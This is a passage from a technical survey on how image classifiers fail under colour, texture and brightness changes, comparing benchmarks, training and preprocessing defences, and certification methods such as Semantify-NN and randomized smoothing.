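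Filtering can also bias the result. Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP to discard pictures in which the object or the requested change is hard to detect. They set the object threshold so that a fifth of real ImageNet photographs would fail. The filter kept 92.6% of the generated pictures with no stated change, 80.3% of those on grass and 60.1% of those in water. Removing the water pictures was right if the water hid the object in most of them, but if the objects were recognizable and CLIP merely struggles to detect them in water, the filter hid part of the weakness that the test was meant to measure. Testers can check by showing people a sample of the rejected pictures.

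### When people find the pictures harder too

In LANCE's human study, people found the original label plausible for 95% of the edited pictures. In one of the failures, the edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". If the ResNet-50 misclassified all of the remaining 5%, when it would normally have got about 80% of them right, these pictures would account for 4 points of the 5.8-point drop in accuracy. The study covered only 50 pictures, so the 95% figure is uncertain.

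The cleanest comparison uses human accuracy on both the original and edited images. Suppose an edit lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 70% and people's from 98% to 90%. The model loses 25 points and people lose 8, so about 17 points of the model's drop are specific to the model.

In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 segmentation models. Their system, Gen4Seg, changes an object's colour or material inside its outline and copies everything outside it from the original image, so the existing pixel labels still apply. It can also change the weather or artistic style of the whole image.

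The score, mIoU, takes the pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to a class and divides them by the pixels that either one assigns to it. If a bus covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels as bus, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80/120, or 67%. These are the averages over the 13 models on the two sets of edited pictures:

| | Reconstruction | Colour | Material | Weather | Style |
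|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-EA | 83.2 | 80.5 | 60.0 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| COCO-EA | 43.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

Changing an object's colour lowered the score by only 2 or 3 points on either set. Yin and colleagues conclude that material matters more than any other change of appearance and suggest that the models rely on texture. The Pascal-EA results support this ranking, but on COCO-EA, changing the weather or style lowered the score more than changing the material. This is probably because COCO-EA's score also covers surroundings such as grass and walls, which an edit to one object doesn't change. People might also hesitate to call a stone statue of a horse a horse, so the 23-point drop for material edits on Pascal-EA should be compared with a human score.

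Yin and colleagues also discard pixels on which another segmentation model's error is more than twice, or less than half, the usual level for that class. This removes artefacts, but it can also remove pixels where the edit itself made the models fail, in which case the true drop is larger than the measured one.

### Benchmarks made from failures

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of 113 kinds of object with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept only the 4,835 pictures that four models all got wrong and that people could still recognize. A CLIP model that wasn't one of the four scored 21.9% on them, compared with 68.0% on ImageNet.

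This drop of 46 points reflects how the pictures were selected, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to background or texture. Before the selection, one of the larger CLIP models correctly classified 95.8% of the pictures with unusual backgrounds, 94.0% of those with unusual textures and 93.8% of those with unusual materials. Zhang and colleagues also selected ordinary ImageNet photographs by the same rule, and the smaller CLIP model scored only 11.1% on those. Pictures that four models misclassify tend to be misclassified by a fifth, whatever they show. ImageNet-D is a useful collection of hard cases, but testers who want to know what a model depends on need all the pictures, including those the models got right.

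Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, also started from failures but then tested their explanations for them. They studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. From 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, it and human annotators picked 194 in which a spurious feature seemed responsible, such as an umbrella that makes a model say it is raining on a sunny day. For each, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the feature.

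With ten pictures on each side, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. A model that was right half the time regardless of the feature would show such a gap by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would show it about a third of the time. Nearly two-thirds of the cases passed, so many of the dependences are probably real, but some are likely due to chance. Using fifty pictures on each side would remove most of the chance results.

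On the original 124 questions, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, slightly below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. Part of the gap is again due to selecting questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

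### Edits that should change the answer

Vision-language models can also fail by giving the same answer after an edit that should change it. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) replaces one object in a photograph with another to test whether models report an object because it usually appears with the others in the scene. It contains 757 original photographs and 1,387 edited versions. If a model still reports a keyboard after it has been replaced, the model may be inferring the keyboard from the desk and monitor.

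The original picture is an essential control. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs each edited picture with its original to check that the model could answer the question before the edit. If a model can't count the legs of an ordinary dog, its failure on a five-legged dog doesn't show that it relies on what dogs usually look like.

### Whether repairs help on real data

If a model depends on a spurious feature, training it to ignore that feature should improve its accuracy on real photographs in which the feature is missing. Li and colleagues tried this by randomly swapping the backgrounds of 8,781 training photographs. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet, from 6.5% to 9.4% on a set of unusually hard real photographs, and from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E. The gain on the edited pictures in ImageNet-E was no larger than the gain on the ordinary ones in ImageNet.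 The swapping may therefore have helped mainly by adding variety to the training data, rather than by reducing the model's reliance on backgrounds.

To control for extra training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on generated pictures that their chosen models had classified correctly and compared it with one that received more ImageNet photographs instead. One of the test sets, ObjectNet, contains real photographs of household objects in varied positions and rooms.

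| Extra training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.8% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| Generated pictures | 56.6% | 26.1% | 27.9% |

The generated pictures seem to add 4.6 points on ObjectNet, but the ordinary photographs added 3.3, so only 1.3 points can be attributed to the new backgrounds and materials. The advantage over ordinary photographs was much larger on ImageNet-D, at 17.5 points, so much of what the network learned probably applies only to pictures from that generator.

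Repairs can also lower accuracy on ordinary data. When Yin and colleagues trained a segmentation model on street scenes with generated snow, rain, fog and darkness, its score on real photographs of these conditions rose from 41.5 to 46.7, but its score on ordinary street photographs fell from 70.5 to 65.8. Another method in the same comparison reached 50.1 in bad conditions and lost almost nothing on ordinary streets, so the drop is avoidable.

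Yang and colleagues found a larger trade-off when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B, a vision-language model, on generated pictures with misleading features. Its accuracy on real questions with misleading features that it hadn't seen in training rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. In the training pictures, the most obvious cue always pointed to the wrong answer, so the model may have learned to avoid relying on obvious cues in general. When the researchers mixed ordinary questions into the training, the model got 71.2% of the misleading questions and 64.7% of the ordinary ones right.

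## Training and preprocessing defences

Teaching a model to ignore one spurious feature gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for changes the training didn't cover. Anyone comparing defences needs to know how much each one reduces accuracy on ordinary images, which changes it misses, and whether anyone who knows how it works has tried to attack it.

### Random colour shifts in training

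The simplest defence is to add recoloured pictures to the training data. In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 photographs and on copies whose hue and saturation were shifted at random across their full ranges. They attacked this network with their search, allowing up to 1,000 tries per image. Its accuracy under attack was 69.1%, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary VGG16. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%.

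The search tested the defence directly by querying the defended network, and the training had covered every shift the search could make. The attack still fooled the network on about 23% of the images it had classified correctly. If the network is wrong on only 1% of the possible shifts of a photograph, training will rarely include one of them, but an attacker with 1,000 tries will almost certainly find one.

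Random shifts work here because the attack varies only two numbers. Random changes are much less likely to include the worst settings of an attack that varies thousands. Hosseini and Poovendran also expected their network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of semantic change.

### Training against ReColorAdv

Adversarial training replaces the random shift with the most harmful one that an attack can find. In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi gave a trained ResNet-32 50 more passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, altering half the pictures in each batch with a 100-step attack. They then attacked each network for 300 steps with full access to it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

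| Defence | Unaltered | ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | Pixels, 8/255 | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Training on ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Training on pixel changes | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| Training on both at once | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Greyscale | 88.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Greyscale, training on ReColorAdv | 85.8 | 38.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

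Training on ReColorAdv gave almost no protection against small pixel changes. A network trained on both attacks at once did worse under the combined attack than one trained on pixel changes alone. It was almost four points more accurate than the pixel-trained network on unaltered pictures, so it may have learned mostly from the unaltered half of each batch.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* later reported much better results from the same idea. With the same colour limits but a ResNet-50, training against ReColorAdv gave 65.0% accuracy under that attack and 93.4% on unaltered pictures. The 45.8% therefore depends heavily on the network and the training procedure.

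### Why greyscale doesn't help

Converting every picture to greyscale seems an obvious answer to a colour attack. But ReColorAdv also changes lightness, and greyscale keeps that change.

The usual greyscale conversion adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. A brick red of (200, 60, 40) and a green of (40, 140, 50) both become a grey of about 100. ReColorAdv in RGB can raise all three channels of the red by 25 steps and lower those of the green by 25. The greys are then about 125 and 75, which creates a strong edge that was absent from the greyscale version of the original image. The smoothness penalty does little to prevent this, because the two colours are far apart in RGB space.

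Converting images to greyscale should work much better against cAdv and ColorFool, which leave lightness unchanged. An attacker who knew about the conversion would use a lightness attack such as ALA instead.

### Training on several changes and their order

A recolouring can come with a tilt of the camera or a change in exposure. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, developed Generalized Adversarial Training (GAT) for such combinations. It covers six changes:

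- hue, by any amount around the colour wheel;
- saturation and contrast, each multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3;
- brightness, by up to 0.2 either way on a scale from 0 to 1;
- rotation, by up to 10 degrees either way;
- pixel changes within L-infinity 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

The order of the changes affects the result. Multiplying a pixel value of 0.5 by 1.3 and then adding 0.2 gives 0.85, while adding first gives 0.91. Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every picture.

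The attack instead keeps a 6 × 6 table $Z$, in which $z_{ij}$ is the weight given to making change $j$ at step $i$. Every row and column adds up to 1. To compare placements, it builds a blended picture in six steps, each of which mixes all six changes:

$$x^i=\sum_{j=1}^{6}z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j).$$

Here $A_j$ is a change and $\delta_j$ its strength. The gradient of the classifier's loss on the final blend shows which placements raise the loss most. The attack adds this gradient to $Z$, takes the exponential of every entry, and rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1 again. It then converts $Z$ into a single order.

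It makes the six changes to the real picture in that order, adjusting the strength of each one before it goes on to the next:

$$\delta_k\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial L/\partial\delta_k)\big).$$

The clip keeps the strength within its permitted range, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Training uses seven steps per change and testing uses ten. GAT trains the classifier on the resulting images, starting from an Lp-robust model because training from scratch was unstable. A version that needs less computation picks the order of the changes at random.

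The results are percentages for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. "Five changes" excludes the pixel changes, and the pixel column uses AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | Hue only | Five changes | Pixels only | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel changes | 87.0 | 70.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 | 3.7 |
| GAT, random order | 82.3 | 81.2 | 66.0 | 38.7 | 18.8 |
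| GAT, searched order | 82.1 | 80.6 | 66.6 | 41.9 | 21.8 |

GAT did much better than the other networks against combined changes. Against hue alone, it did no better than the ordinary network, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 13 points lower. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where the two networks had nearly equal accuracy under the hue attack (51.0% and 50.9%). When the attack also changed saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, GAT's accuracy fell to 38.9% and the ordinary network's to 21.1%.

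The hue attack in this test was weak, though. Each of its ten steps shifts the hue by at least 45 degrees on the colour wheel, so it tries only about ten hues. It fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the images that the network had classified correctly, about as often as a single random hue shift fooled Hosseini and Poovendran's VGG16. The printed formula also stops at the end of the wheel instead of wrapping round, so a blue at 240 degrees shifted by 180 would become red instead of yellow. GAT's 81.2% is therefore not comparable with the 69.1% from random augmentation, which was measured against an attack allowed up to 1,000 tries. GAT might hold up far better than an ordinary network against the longer search, but Hsiung and colleagues didn't run it.

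GAT was tested against an attacker with full access, but only using the attack it had been trained on, run for a few more steps. An attacker who knew the defence could choose a different attack, such as ReColorAdv.

To test whether the search during training was necessary, Hsiung and colleagues applied random versions of the five semantic changes to the training set, then ran ordinary adversarial training. A WideResNet that was already pixel-robust reached 47.5% accuracy under the five changes after this training, compared with 67.8% for GAT with random order. But they generated the random changes in advance. Fresh random changes on every pass, as Hosseini and Poovendran used, might have narrowed the gap.

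Training the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with eight V100 graphics processors took about 16 hours with random order and 28 hours with searched order. The searched order added only 0.6 points under the five changes and 3 points under all six. On ImageNet, training took about three days on 64 processors even with random order.

### Training within a perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training doesn't list the changes in advance. It searches for the most harmful picture within a limit on LPIPS, the automatic measure of visual difference. LPIPS runs both pictures through a neural network, rescales the responses of its layers, collects them into a long list $\phi(x)$, and measures the distance between the two lists. The training problem is

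$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon}L\big(F_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)\right].$$

Either a separate network or the classifier itself can compute $\phi$. In the researchers' study of seven kinds of attack, LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change.

The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes. The perceptual row gives results for the version that uses the classifier itself.

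| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | ReColorAdv | Pixels | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ReColorAdv | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 65.0 | 8.5 | 90.1 | 69.3 | 0.2 |
| Pixel changes | 86.8 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 81.7 | 37.5 | 55.7 |
| Perceptual | 82.4 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 72.6 | 45.1 | 45.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the perceptual network withstood ReColorAdv better than the network trained against it, even though the perceptual network had not seen the attack in training. On ImageNet-100 it did much worse than the ReColorAdv-trained network, partly because it was less accurate on unaltered pictures. It also kept a smaller share of that accuracy under attack, 62% against 77%. But it resisted a wider range of attacks. It classified 32.5% of the ImageNet-100 pictures correctly under every one of the five attacks in the comparison, while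 the network trained on ReColorAdv scored 0.0%.

The researchers also attacked their own defence with a stronger search inside an LPIPS limit, which reduced accuracy to 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The good results against ReColorAdv therefore don't extend to every attack within the distance that the training was meant to cover.

Large recolourings are a separate weakness. The perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network was 17.5% accurate under Hsiung and colleagues' five semantic changes, compared with 44.2% for an ordinary network. Shifting hues anywhere around the colour wheel probably takes most pictures well beyond the LPIPS limit used in training. Training against changes that people can hardly see does little for a user who needs cars recognised in any colour.

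### Training on generated attributes

For attributes such as make-up or skin tone, the training pictures have to come from a generator. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) used StyleGAN, which builds a picture from codes at different levels of detail. The coarse codes affect properties such as pose, and the fine ones mainly affect the colour scheme.

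Their method, AdvMix, divides the codes into a part $z_\parallel$ that determines the label and a part $z_\perp$ that should not affect it. It keeps the first part and searches for the replacement of the second that harms the classifier most:

$$\max_{\tilde z_\perp}\;L\big(F(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp)),\,y\big).$$

Here dec is the generator. If the classifier detects smiles, the search can give a smiling face the colouring of another face, and the correct label is still "smiling".

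AdvMix reduced a smile detector's error rate by 21% in relative terms, which would take an error rate of 10% to 7.9%. Gowal and colleagues present this result as evidence of better generalization, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about the training and used a different face editor.

The method also depends on dividing the codes correctly. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always know which properties should affect the label. If the fine codes also alter the mouth slightly, the search will find those alterations and the detector will learn from wrong labels. A tester can check for this by asking people to label a sample of the most harmful mixtures.

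### Compressing and smoothing the input

A defender can clean each picture before classifying it instead of retraining the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Feature squeezing either reduces the number of levels per colour channel or smooths the picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* reports the percentage of altered images that still fooled a ResNet-50 after such cleaning. These figures probably count an attack as successful only if the model chose the label the attacker wanted.

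| Cleaning | Carlini and Wagner | cAdv, 1 cluster | cAdv, 4 clusters | tAdv, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 11.5 | 52.3 | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| 32 levels per channel | 30.5 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| 16 levels per channel | 12.0 | 47.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 |
| 2 × 2 smoothing | 22.0 | 36.3 | 34.3 | 54.9 |
| 3 × 3 smoothing | 14.5 | 50.5 | 40.8 | 38.9 |
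| Averaging of similar patches | 18.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 40.6 |

Cleaning the images stopped most of the pixel attacks, but at least a third of the colour and texture attacks still worked. Rounding pixel values to 16 levels puts neighbouring levels 17 steps apart, which erases many changes of a few steps. cAdv's changes are much larger and cover smooth patches, so neither rounding nor smoothing can remove them. Of the filters, 2 × 2 smoothing worked best against cAdv and compression worked best against tAdv.

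These figures make the defence look stronger than it is, because Bhattad and colleagues made the images against the unprotected network and cleaned them afterwards. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it in the search. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can ignore it when calculating the gradient and apply it when checking the label. The hue and saturation search doesn't need that adjustment, since it uses only the whole system's output label. The paper doesn't give the ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered pictures after cleaning, so it's unclear how much accuracy the defence loses on them.

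### Purifying the input with a diffusion model

Diffusion-based purification, a more elaborate kind of cleaning, adds enough random noise to the picture to drown out the attacker's changes. A diffusion model then removes the noise and returns what should be an ordinary picture.

Noise hides a change to one pixel much better than a change that thousands of pixels share. If the noise has a standard deviation of 64 steps, an 8-step change to a single pixel is only an eighth as large. Averaged over 10,000 neighbouring pixels, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.64 steps, so an 8-step shift in all of them is more than 12 times as large. The diffusion model can therefore still detect the new colour, and is unlikely to change it back if it is plausible, as with a red car turned blue.

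Adding more noise would hide more of the recolouring, but it would also let the model alter the object more. In the ImageNet-E test, adding and removing noise lowered accuracy even without an attack, and Wang and Cullina's attack succeeded far more often when it could add more noise.

Purification results against pixel attacks are poor evidence of how well purification defends against recolouring. A useful test would run the hue search and cAdv against the purifier and classifier together. Because purification is random, the attacker should get several purified versions of each candidate picture. The tester should then report how often the final picture fools the system when it is purified with fresh noise.

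### Choosing a defence

How much a defence is worth depends on how many of the pictures will be attacked. Let $c$ be the accuracy it costs on unaltered pictures and $g$ the accuracy it gains under attack. If all errors are equally serious, it pays off when the share of attacked pictures exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

For random colour augmentation, $c$ is 3.7 and $g$ is 63.4, so the threshold is 3.7/67.1, or 5.5%. The others work out as follows, each for its own attack:

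| Defence, compared with ordinary training | Attack | Pays off above |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour shifts, CIFAR-10 | Hue and saturation search | 5.5% |
| Training on ReColorAdv, CIFAR-10 | ReColorAdv | 2.1% |
| Training on ReColorAdv, ImageNet-100 | ReColorAdv | 0% |
| Perceptual training, CIFAR-10 | ReColorAdv | 14.9% |
| Perceptual training, ImageNet-100 | ReColorAdv | 27.9% |
| GAT, random order, CIFAR-10 | Five semantic changes | 37.2% |
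| GAT, random order, ImageNet | Five semantic changes | 46.8% |

The thresholds for GAT look high because an ordinary network is so accurate on unaltered pictures. Someone switching from a pixel-robust model would lose much less accuracy on those pictures, so the thresholds fall to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 7.4% on ImageNet. That user would, however, lose about 8 to 10 points of accuracy under pixel attacks.

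Random augmentation over the expected range is a sensible starting point when the changes come from lighting, cameras or paint and nobody is searching for errors. It is also reasonable against an attacker who can only shift all the colours together. Training on ReColorAdv suits small, smooth recolourings if pixel attacks are not a concern. GAT is the better candidate when colour changes come with rotation or changes of exposure, and perceptual training is the better candidate when the attacker could use any method but has to keep the change hard to see. AdvMix makes sense only where a good generator exists and people agree on which attributes are irrelevant. Filters can be added to any of these, but a tester should not count a filter as protection until an attack that includes it has failed.

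The range of colours used in training has to match the range that objects with the same label can have. Full hue shifts are harmless for cars, but they would teach a model for skin lesions or traffic lights to ignore colour differences that determine the correct label.

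## Proving robustness to brightness, contrast, hue and saturation

Accuracy under attack can fall further if someone finds a stronger attack, as the weak hue attack in the test of GAT showed. A certificate doesn't depend on any particular attack, because it is a proof that a model's prediction stays the same for every change in a stated range, either with certainty or with a stated high probability.

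Colour changes are better candidates for a proof than their size suggests, because they can be described with few parameters. They can move channel values by 160 steps, while most verifiers can handle only a few. But a hue shift is a single number, so the hue-shifted versions of a CIFAR-10 picture lie on one closed curve. The picture's brightness and contrast changes form a two-dimensional surface. An L-infinity verifier, by comparison, has to allow all 3,072 channel values to vary separately.

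### Why a grid of hues is not a proof

With only one number to vary, a tester might try many values, as several recent evaluations do. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measured the accuracy of nine models at hue angles 36 degrees apart. *ColorBench* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models, uses shifts of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws hue shifts at random from the whole wheel. Such tests can find failures and estimate average accuracy, but they don't rule out failures at untested angles.

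A finer grid still leaves some values untested. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who tries a million rotation angles between 0 and 90 degrees. If the attack fails at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees, it could still succeed at an angle in between.

Hue is an exception if the system rounds every channel to a whole step after the shift, because only finitely many pictures are then possible. A hue shift moves one channel of a pixel at a time, and a full turn of the colour wheel moves a pixel through at most 6 × 255 = 1,530 single steps. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so a full turn produces at most about 1.57 million different pictures. A program that calculated exactly where each step occurs could classify all of them in under three minutes at 10,000 pictures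 per second, which would be a proof for the rounded pictures. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels the limit is about 77 million, and adding a second parameter such as saturation makes the number far larger.

### Semantify-NN: the colour change as a layer

Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, checks whole intervals of hue shifts instead of separate values. It adds a new layer in front of the classifier. This layer takes the hue shift $\epsilon$ as input and produces the recoloured picture. The photograph is a fixed part of the network, so existing Lp verifiers can treat $\epsilon$ like a pixel that may vary within a small range.

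These verifiers work best on networks built from ReLUs, functions that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hue fits this well, because each channel follows straight lines as the hue turns. Measure hue on a scale from 0 to 6, so that 1 unit is 60 degrees, and let $h'$ be a pixel's hue after the shift. If $m$ is the pixel's smallest channel value and $d$ the gap between its smallest and largest, the new red value is

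$$R'=m+d\,\big(1-\sigma_1(h')+\sigma_2(h')+\sigma_4(h')-\sigma_5(h')\big),\qquad \sigma_i(h')=\max(h'-i,\,0).$$

The expression in brackets stays at 1 until $h'=1$, falls to 0 at $h'=2$, stays there until $h'=4$ and rises back to 1 at $h'=5$. Each $\sigma_i$ adds one of the four bends. Green and blue follow the same pattern, 2 and 4 units further round the hue wheel.

For the brick red (200, 60, 40) from earlier, $m$ is 40, $d$ is 160 and the hue is 0.125. A shift of 1 unit makes $h'=1.125$, so the bracket is 0.875 and the new red value is 40 + 160 × 0.875 = 180. The pixel becomes (180, 200, 40), a yellowish green.

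Mohapatra and colleagues use HSL, a relative of HSV with lightness in place of value. The choice doesn't affect hue shifts, which leave $m$ and $d$ unchanged in both spaces, but it does affect saturation shifts. If the brick red loses all its saturation, it becomes a grey of 120 in HSL and a grey of 200 in HSV. Their saturation certificates therefore don't cover the saturation shifts in Hosseini and Poovendran's search.

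### Bounding the output and splitting the range

The verifier takes an interval of hue shifts and calculates bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. From these it gets a lower bound on the correct label's score minus another label's score. If that bound is above zero, no shift in the interval can make the other label score higher.

The limits are loose because the verifier replaces each ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. If a ReLU's input can be anything from −1 to 1, the upper line rises from 0 to 1 over that range. At an input of 0, the verifier therefore allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. Such errors build up over many layers. If the input range is split at 0, the ReLU is a straight line on each side and the error disappears.

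Splitting the range also helps because, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove, when one pass of such a verifier certifies a set of pictures, it also certifies every blend of them. The average of a pure red picture and a pure green one is a dark yellow that no hue shift of either can produce. If the classifier misclassifies that blend, the verifier can't certify red and green in the same pass, even if every real hue shift is safe. Checking smaller intervals separately avoids most of these blends. The running time grows in proportion to the number of intervals, but a few were enough for colour.

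The table converts their average hue ranges to degrees in either direction. The first column of results comes from an ordinary verifier that gives each pixel its own limit and lets the pixels change independently.

| Network | Pixel limits | Colour layer | Colour layer, range split | Grid attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
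| Traffic signs, fully connected | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| The same, with recoloured signs in training | 5.5° | 47° | 144° | 148° |

The proof covers shifts up to the value in the fourth column, and the attack had found an error by the value in the fifth. Robustness to shifts between the two values is unknown. For the first network the gap is 29 degrees, which could mean that the verifier's bounds are loose or that the network first fails below 87 degrees and the grid missed it. The gaps were small for saturation and lightness. The certified saturation shifts averaged 0.31 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and attacks succeeded at 0.34 to 0.47.

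The average would be 58 degrees even if half the pictures had a range of 116 degrees and the other half had none, so most pictures aren't necessarily safe up to 58 degrees. The test also used only one randomly chosen wrong label for each of 200 pictures, so the ranges against all wrong labels are probably shorter. The networks were weak even by 2019 standards and correctly classified only 60% to 70% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

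### Smoothing over brightness

Verifiers of this kind are too slow for ImageNet networks, and their bounds are too loose. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the network's output. A program makes many randomly changed copies of the picture, runs the original classifier $h$ on each and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting classifier, not to $h$. The best-known version, from Cohen et al. (2019), adds random noise to the pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) instead randomizes the parameter of the change, such as the angle of a rotation. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extends this to brightness and contrast.

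Suppose an attacker adds $b$ to every channel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The vote then adds a random amount $\beta$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier $h$ receives $x+b+\beta$, so the attacker has only moved the mean of the distribution from 0 to $b$.

On the original picture, let the winning label have a vote share of at least $p_A$ and every other label a share of at most $p_B$. In the worst case for the winner, $h$ returns its label only at the end of the brightness range that the attacker is moving away from. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The winner's share after the attack is then at least

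$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-|b|/\sigma\big).$$

In the worst case for the runner-up's limit, $h$ returns that label only at the other end, and its share grows to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+|b|/\sigma)$. The winner stays ahead as long as the first number is larger, which gives

$$|b|<\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.3$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the limit is 0.15 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.38. If the attacker brightens the picture by 0.2, the winning class still has at least 73% of the vote. At 0.4, the guaranteed share drops to 48%, so the proof fails, although the label may well stay the same.

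### Adding contrast

The brightness proof relies on the fact that adding $b$ and then $\beta$ is the same as adding $b+\beta$ once. Contrast and brightness together don't combine so simply. Li and colleagues write the joint change as $e^k(x+b)$, where $k$ sets the contrast. If the attacker applies $(k,b)$ and the vote then applies a random $(\kappa,\beta)$, the result is

$$e^{\kappa}\big(e^{k}(x+b)+\beta\big)=e^{k+\kappa}\big(x+b+e^{-k}\beta\big).$$

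The contrast parameters add up, but the attacker's contrast has also changed the spread of the random brightness from $\sigma_b$ to $e^{-k}\sigma_b$. The proof deals with this in two stages. It first works out how far the new spread could lower the winner's share, from $p_A$ to some $\tilde p_A$, and then treats the rest as a shift. The label is safe if

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e^{k}b}{\sigma_b}\right)^2}<\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A).$$

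For example, let both standard deviations be 0.4 and $p_A$ be 0.99. The attacker sets $b$ to 0.2 and multiplies the contrast by 1.4, so $k$ is 0.34. The narrower spread lowers the guaranteed share to 0.986. The left side is 1.09 and the right side is 2.20, so the certificate holds. To cover a whole rectangle of contrast and brightness changes, Li and colleagues check two of its corners under a slightly stricter condition.

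### Clipping, and why hue is easier

Li and colleagues assume that pixel values can go above 1 or below 0. Image files can't store such values, so real software clips them. A pixel of 0.9 that becomes 0.4 brighter and then 0.4 darker should return to 0.9. With clipping, it goes to 1 and then to 0.6, so the two changes no longer add together as the proof requires. The proof therefore doesn't apply when an attacker submits a picture that is already clipped. Clipping after the vote's own random change doesn't affect the proof, because it can count as part of $h$.

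Rotation has a similar difficulty because the software has to interpolate between pixels. Fischer and colleagues estimate the largest error that interpolation causes and make $h$ robust to pixel changes of that size. Their limits on the error were between 0.45 and 1.35 in $L_2$ distance. If an attack pushed 10,000 pixels of bright sky 0.3 beyond white in all three channels, the clipping error could reach about 52, so this method is unlikely to work for strong changes of brightness. Semantify-NN avoids the problem because it can represent clipping with two more ReLUs.

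Clipping also affects what a certificate guarantees in deployment, where the system receives only the picture after the attack. If brightness changes add together, a certificate of 0.38 around the altered picture includes the original, provided that the attacker shifted the brightness by less than 0.38. Fischer and colleagues call this an individual guarantee. Once bright areas have been clipped to white, no brightness change can restore the original. Certificates from the test set then indicate only how often similar pictures should be safe.

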